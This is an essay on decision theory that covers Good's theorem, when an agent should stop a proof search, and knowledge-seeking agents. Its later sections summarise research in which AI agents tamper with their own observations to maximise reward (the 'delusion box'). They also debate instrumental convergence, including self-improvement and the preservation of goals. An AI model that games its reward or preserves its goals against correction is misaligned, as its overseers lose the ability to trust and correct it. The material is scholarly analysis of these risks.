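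The information can still do harm. If it is windy, the agent will learn that it isn't rainy, go out, and get 6 instead of 8. Good's theorem is only about what the agent should expect before getting the information.

To prove it, let e₁, e₂, … be the possible pieces of information, a₁, a₂, … the available acts, and EU(a | e) the expected utility of act a given information e. Then:

- Value of learning first = Σₖ Cr(eₖ) × maxⱼ EU(aⱼ | eₖ)
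- Value of choosing now = maxⱼ Σₖ Cr(eₖ) × EU(aⱼ | eₖ)

An agent that learns before it chooses can pick the best act for each piece of information it might get, instead of one act for all of them. Learning first can't lower the expected value of its choice, because it can still do what it would have done anyway. It raises the expected value whenever the agent might learn something that would change its choice.

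### Exceptions to Good's theorem

The proof assumes that learning doesn't affect what the acts are worth. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who can find out who the villain is before choosing. They should refuse, because knowing would spoil the novel. A mathematician who enjoys working on a problem might refuse to hear the solution for the same reason. One could count the lost enjoyment as a hidden cost, which would mean the information wasn't free.

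In another of its examples, a predictor has put $1 in a black box if she thought you would look out of the window, and $2 in a white box if she thought you wouldn't. You think the two predictions are equally likely. If you don't look, you will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you do look, you will conclude that she predicted it and take the black box, which by your present estimate is worth only 50 cents. You expect to do worse if you look because the act of looking changes your opinion about the boxes, whatever you see outside.

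The theorem also assumes that an agent can tell exactly what it has learned. Pettigrew gives an example with four equally likely possibilities, which we can picture as positions 1 to 4 around a ring. The agent learns only that it isn't at the position opposite its own. It can bet that its position is even or that its position is odd. Either bet costs 6 and pays 10 if it wins. Before learning anything, the agent should refuse both bets. But at position 1 it learns that it isn't at 3, which leaves 1, 2 and 4. Two of these are even, so it bets on even and loses. The same reasoning makes it lose at every other position.

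An agent that knew exactly what it had learned would avoid this, because only an agent at position 1 learns that it isn't at position 3. But real agents don't always know exactly what their evidence is.

Good also assumed that the agent will use the information well. The program in the five-and-ten problem finds a true theorem about its own payoffs and takes the smaller bill because of it. The program would have done better without searching, even if the search used no resources.

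### Information from thinking

As it stands, Good's theorem doesn't apply to a proof search, because an agent that obeyed the standard laws of probability would have nothing to learn by thinking. Leonard Savage, whose version of decision theory Good used, saw that this makes the theory too demanding. Someone who has to bet on a distant digit of π can comply with the theory only by working out the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the bet is worth.

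Ian Hacking's 1967 remedy was to let an agent give some credence to logically inconsistent possibilities that it hasn't yet ruled out. Thinking then resembles observation, since both eliminate possibilities. In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew (2020) develops this into a fuller account of how an agent should reduce its logical ignorance.

Pettigrew's later essay gives the example of Jonas, a student who wants to know whether the formula p → (q → p) is true whatever p and q are. He draws a truth table with four rows. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to fill in the final column, and before he starts he gives each a credence of 1/16. Only one of them has "true" in every row. With each row he completes, his credence that the formula is always true rises, to 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and finally 1.

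On this account, an agent can compare an hour of thought with an hour of observation and choose the one with the higher expected utility. Hacking used the same idea to answer the objection that his theory is too lenient because it seems to excuse someone who is unsure whether "it is raining or it isn't" is true. Working out such a simple truth takes almost no effort and is often useful, so an agent that hasn't done so has usually made a bad choice.

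Good's theorem then applies to a proof search of fixed length. A search through the first million candidate proofs will find a proof, a refutation or neither, and the agent will know which. If the search uses no resources and contains no mistakes, it can't lower the agent's expected utility except in the kinds of case above. The theorem doesn't imply that the agent should search until it finds an answer, because that search might never end. An agent that had to decide whether to press a button would then never decide. The guarantee also fails if the agent makes a mistake in its reasoning. If Jonas accidentally wrote "false" in the second row, he would become certain of something untrue.

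### A search with a price

The following model is invented for illustration. An agent thinks there is a 50% chance that E can be proved or disproved from axioms it accepts. If it can, each step of the search has a 10% chance of finding the answer. Finding the answer adds 100 to the agent's utility, and each step subtracts 1.

After n steps without an answer, Bayes's theorem gives the agent's credence that E is decidable:

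0.5 × 0.9ⁿ / (0.5 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.5)

The next step finds an answer with a tenth of this probability, so its expected gain is 10 times the credence.

| Steps without an answer | Credence that E is decidable | Expected gain from the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 0.259 | 2.59 |
| 20 | 0.108 | 1.08 |
| 21 | 0.099 | 0.99 |

After 20 empty steps, another step is still worth slightly more than the effort it takes, but after 21 it isn't. No later step would be worth it either, because each empty step lowers the agent's credence that an answer exists. So the agent stops after 21 empty steps, although its credence is still about 10%. At the start, this plan has an expected value of about 29.6, after subtracting the effort of searching.

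The agent is still interested in E and hasn't proved it undecidable. If the cost of a step fell to 0.5, it should start again and take up to seven more steps. Pettigrew makes the general point that an agent should reopen an inquiry, just as it should begin one, when that becomes the best thing to do. An agent with this attitude can put E aside for good and still respond sensibly if someone suggests a new method.

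Raising the value of an answer tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, only about doubles the number of unsuccessful steps the agent would take before stopping, from 21 to 44.

### Why the search must end

The result doesn't depend on these numbers. Let V be the value of an answer, and let c > 0 be the value lost with each step of the search. Let q be the agent's initial credence that the search would fail however long it went on. Assume q > 0, so the agent isn't certain of success.

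1. Let rₙ be the agent's initial credence that the search would succeed, but only after step n.
2. The probabilities of first succeeding at step 1, at step 2, and so on add up to at most 1. So the sum of those after step n, which is rₙ, approaches 0 as n grows.
3. After n failures, the chance of succeeding later is rₙ/(rₙ + q). Since q stays the same and rₙ approaches 0, this chance approaches 0.
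4. If the agent continues, it can expect to gain at most V × rₙ/(rₙ + q), and it will pay at least c.
5. For some n, the most it can expect to gain is less than c. The agent should stop then, if it hasn't already.

The argument holds even if the chance of success varies from step to step. It also covers searches in which no single step is worth taking alone but several together are, because the comparison is between the effort of one step and everything the agent could gain later.

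This assumes that the agent learns only that it has failed so far. A real search may also produce partial results that make success look more likely. But by a theorem of Paul Lévy, if the search will never succeed, the agent's credence in later success will still approach 0, except in a set of cases to which the agent initially gave probability 0. So partial results can prolong the search, but the agent should expect to give up eventually if there is nothing to find.

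### When the agent never stops

If searching uses no resources, c is 0 and the agent never has a reason to stop, because a small chance of success always remains. An agent with idle time might therefore leave a search for E running forever. By the definition used so far, this is a residual drive, but a very weak one, since the agent would drop the search for anything even slightly more valuable. Physical agents use energy and memory when they search, so for them c is never quite 0.

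An agent may also keep searching forever if there is no limit to how much an answer could be worth. If the value of an answer in the example grew by 12% with every step, it would grow faster than the chance of success shrank, and the next step would always be worth taking. At 5% growth, the agent would still stop eventually.

The remaining exception is an agent that is certain it will succeed, perhaps because it shares Gödel's optimism about reason. Conditionalising never lowers a credence of 1, so in the example the agent would stay certain after any number of failures, every step would have an expected gain of 10, and it would never stop. If E were undecidable, it would lose 1 per step forever.

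But even certainty of eventual success doesn't always justify continuing a search. Suppose the chance of success is ½ on the first step, ⅓ on the second if the first fails, ¼ on the third if the second fails, and so on. The search is certain to succeed eventually. From the hundredth step on, though, each step has less than a 1 in 100 chance of finding an answer worth 100, so the expected gain is too small to justify the step. An agent could therefore agree with Gödel that every question has an answer and still sensibly give up on most of them.

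### How much depends on the prior

Failing to find a proof would be much more informative if the agent knew how long the shortest proof could be. But no program can calculate, for every sentence, a length within which a proof must appear if there is one. If a program could, an agent could use it to decide whether any given sentence is provable by checking every string up to that length, and no program can decide this for every sentence.

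So any proof-search program that always stops eventually will sometimes give up on a sentence that has a proof. Otherwise, giving up would show that no proof existed, and the program would again decide provability. An agent that stops at a sensible time may therefore miss an answer it would have found later, and this doesn't show that its stopping rule was bad.

When the agent stops depends mostly on its *prior*, the credence it starts with. In the example, an agent with a prior of 0.5 gives up after 21 empty steps. With a prior of 0.9 it gives up after 42, with 0.99 after 65, and with 0.05 it never begins. All of these agents respond correctly to the same failures. An agent can base its prior on how often similar equations turned out to be decidable, or use credences like those of a logical inductor, but nothing guarantees that E resembles the equations it has already settled.

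The assumption of a fixed 10% chance per step is also unrealistic. Mathematicians may make no visible progress on a problem for decades and then solve it with an idea from another field. The general argument still holds without this assumption, but it shows only that the agent should stop at some point, which could be after a thousand years.

### Four things an agent might want

How much an answer is worth depends on the agent's goal, which might be to act well, to have a proof, to know the truth about E, or to know the answer to every question. Each goal gives the agent different reasons to adopt new axioms or change itself.

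| Goal | Would new axioms help? | Would changing itself help? |
|---|---|---|
| To act well where E matters | Only if they improve its decisions | Only if the new version decides better |
| To have a proof from Peano arithmetic | No | Only in finding an existing proof sooner |
| To have a proof from any axioms | Yes, even arbitrary ones | It has no need to |
| To know whether E has a solution | Only if it has good grounds to believe them | Yes, if the new version can find such grounds |
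| To know the answer to every question | Yes, but never enough | Yes, but never enough |

An agent that only wants to act well can run out of reasons to inquire long before it is certain. As Pettigrew explains, more information has no practical value once none of it would change the agent's decision, or once any that might change it is not worth the resources needed to get it. If the agent has to bet at even odds on whether E has a solution, and is 95% confident that it has none, it needs a proof only if there is a realistic chance that looking for one would reverse its bet.

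An agent that will accept a proof from any axioms at all can prove "E has no solution" in one line, by adding that sentence as an axiom. But it could just as easily add "E has a solution". Since Peano arithmetic doesn't settle whether E has a solution, neither addition produces a contradiction, so the agent won't notice if it has chosen the false one. Adopting a sentence this way gives the agent a proof but no knowledge, because even if the sentence is true, the agent only guessed it.

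To know the truth, the agent needs grounds for the new axiom other than its wish for an answer. It might have such grounds for a reflection principle if it understands why the axioms it already accepts are true. Similarly, an agent that rewrote its memory to feel certain about E would know no more than before, but one that changed itself so that it could follow a better argument might find out whether E is true.

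Wanting accurate beliefs gives an agent more lasting reasons to inquire than needing to act does. Pettigrew describes a 1997 theorem by Graham Oddie that resembles Good's but concerns the accuracy of beliefs instead of the quality of decisions. According to the theorem, free evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of an agent's credences, and often raises it. So as long as the agent isn't certain, some possible piece of evidence would probably improve its beliefs. But rationality alone doesn't give an agent this reason to keep inquiring. The agent must also value accuracy for its own sake, and even then it should stop when the improvement is too small to justify the effort.

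An agent that wants to know everything can't finish, because every theory it adopts leaves further questions open. If it values each new answer as much as the last, it should continue as long as answers come quickly enough to justify the effort. But if the total value of all possible answers is finite, it should eventually stop. If each step takes a fixed amount of effort, a plan with some chance of going on forever has infinite expected effort, which no finite gain can justify.

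### Agents that seek knowledge

Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* describes an idealised agent whose only goal is to learn. It receives no external reward and tries to explore its world completely. At the start, it gives a weight to every program that might be producing its observations. Observations rule out some of these programs, and the agent chooses the actions that it expects to leave the least total weight on the rest. For example, if one experiment has a result it can already predict and another will rule out half the weight whatever the result, it chooses the second.

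Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, compare the knowledge-seeking agent with three others, which seek reward, a fixed goal and correct predictions respectively. They give each agent a "delusion box", a device that lets it change its observations before it receives them. They argue that the reward-seeker will set its reward to the maximum, the goal-seeker will produce the observations that count as success, and the prediction-seeker will make its observations trivially predictable. The knowledge-seeker has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the outside world from observations it has written itself.

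Adopting an axiom by decree is similar to what the goal-seeker does with the box. It lets an agent mark a statement "proved" without learning anything, which satisfies an agent that wants only the entry but not one that wants to know whether the statement is true.

The parallel has limits, because Ring and Orseau's agent seeks knowledge of its surroundings, not of mathematics. It also has unlimited computing power, so it never has to decide whether a calculation is worth the effort. In principle it can finish, because once it has enough evidence to predict every future observation, no action will teach it anything more. But it could also watch coin tosses forever, because the model treats the world as a program with no randomness, and each toss seems to rule out programs carrying about half of the remaining weight.

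Schmidhuber, who later proposed the Gödel machine, suggested a different kind of curiosity in 1991. His agent gets a reward when its predictions *improve*. If its error rate on a task falls from 40% to 30%, it is rewarded for the difference. It gets no reward for predicting a clock it already understands, because its predictions are already perfect, and soon gets none for predicting coin tosses, because it never does better than chance. So it loses interest both in what it already knows and in what it can't learn.

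An agent of this kind would probably tire of E even without a proof that E is undecidable. After enough failures, it would expect the next step to fail too and would learn nothing more when it did. But it can't distinguish an impossible problem from one that shows no sign of progress until someone solves it. It might have given up on Fermat's claim within a few years, as it would on E.

### Whether almost any goal favours self-improvement

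The lasting drives discussed so far each come from a particular kind of goal, but in 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that some drives come with almost any goal. For example, a sufficiently capable AI system would try to improve itself, because a better version would be more likely to achieve its goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the thesis of *instrumental convergence*, which says that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means. If Omohundro is right, a rational agent might feel pressure to rebuild itself even if it had no interest in mathematics.

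The stopping model can quantify this pressure. Suppose the agent could rebuild itself to take two search steps with the resources it now uses for one. Before the search starts, this would raise the value of its best plan by about 8.3, from 29.6 to 37.9. After 21 steps without finding a proof, the same change would add only about 1.7, because there is probably nothing to find. The agent should rebuild itself only if the gain exceeds the value it loses by rebuilding. If that loss were 5, rebuilding would be worthwhile at the start but not after the 21 steps.

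Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis. The first is that certain means would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve, and the second is that agents with those goals are likely to pursue those means. The second doesn't follow from the first. Owning a laboratory would help most chemists, but few try to buy one, because it costs too much or they have better ways to spend their time.

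*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to *promote* a goal. If promoting a goal means raising its actual chance of success, self-improvement can't promote the goal of proving E in Peano arithmetic, because no such proof exists. If it means raising the agent's estimate of that chance, self-improvement does promote the goal until the agent learns that there is no proof.

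In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test the thesis, asking what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He finds that such an agent would tend, among other things, to make choices that leave less to chance and to preserve its present desires. These tendencies are only biases, and an agent with the right desires will go against them. According to *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, the existing criticisms of the framework are "far from conclusive". That seems fair if the question is what most powerful agents would do. But an inescapable drive would have to affect every rational agent, not just most of them.

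The equation agent may even have reason not to improve itself. If its goal is to enter only what Peano arithmetic proves, and it has already entered every line it thinks worth the effort, a better version would have little left to do, and rebuilding itself might introduce an error.

An agent with an endless goal could also change itself by deleting the goal. Gallow's second tendency suggests that it usually wouldn't, because an agent that wants every answer can foresee that it would find fewer of them without this desire. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an agent could stop wanting to know everything, or keep the goal and go on searching, without thereby being irrational.
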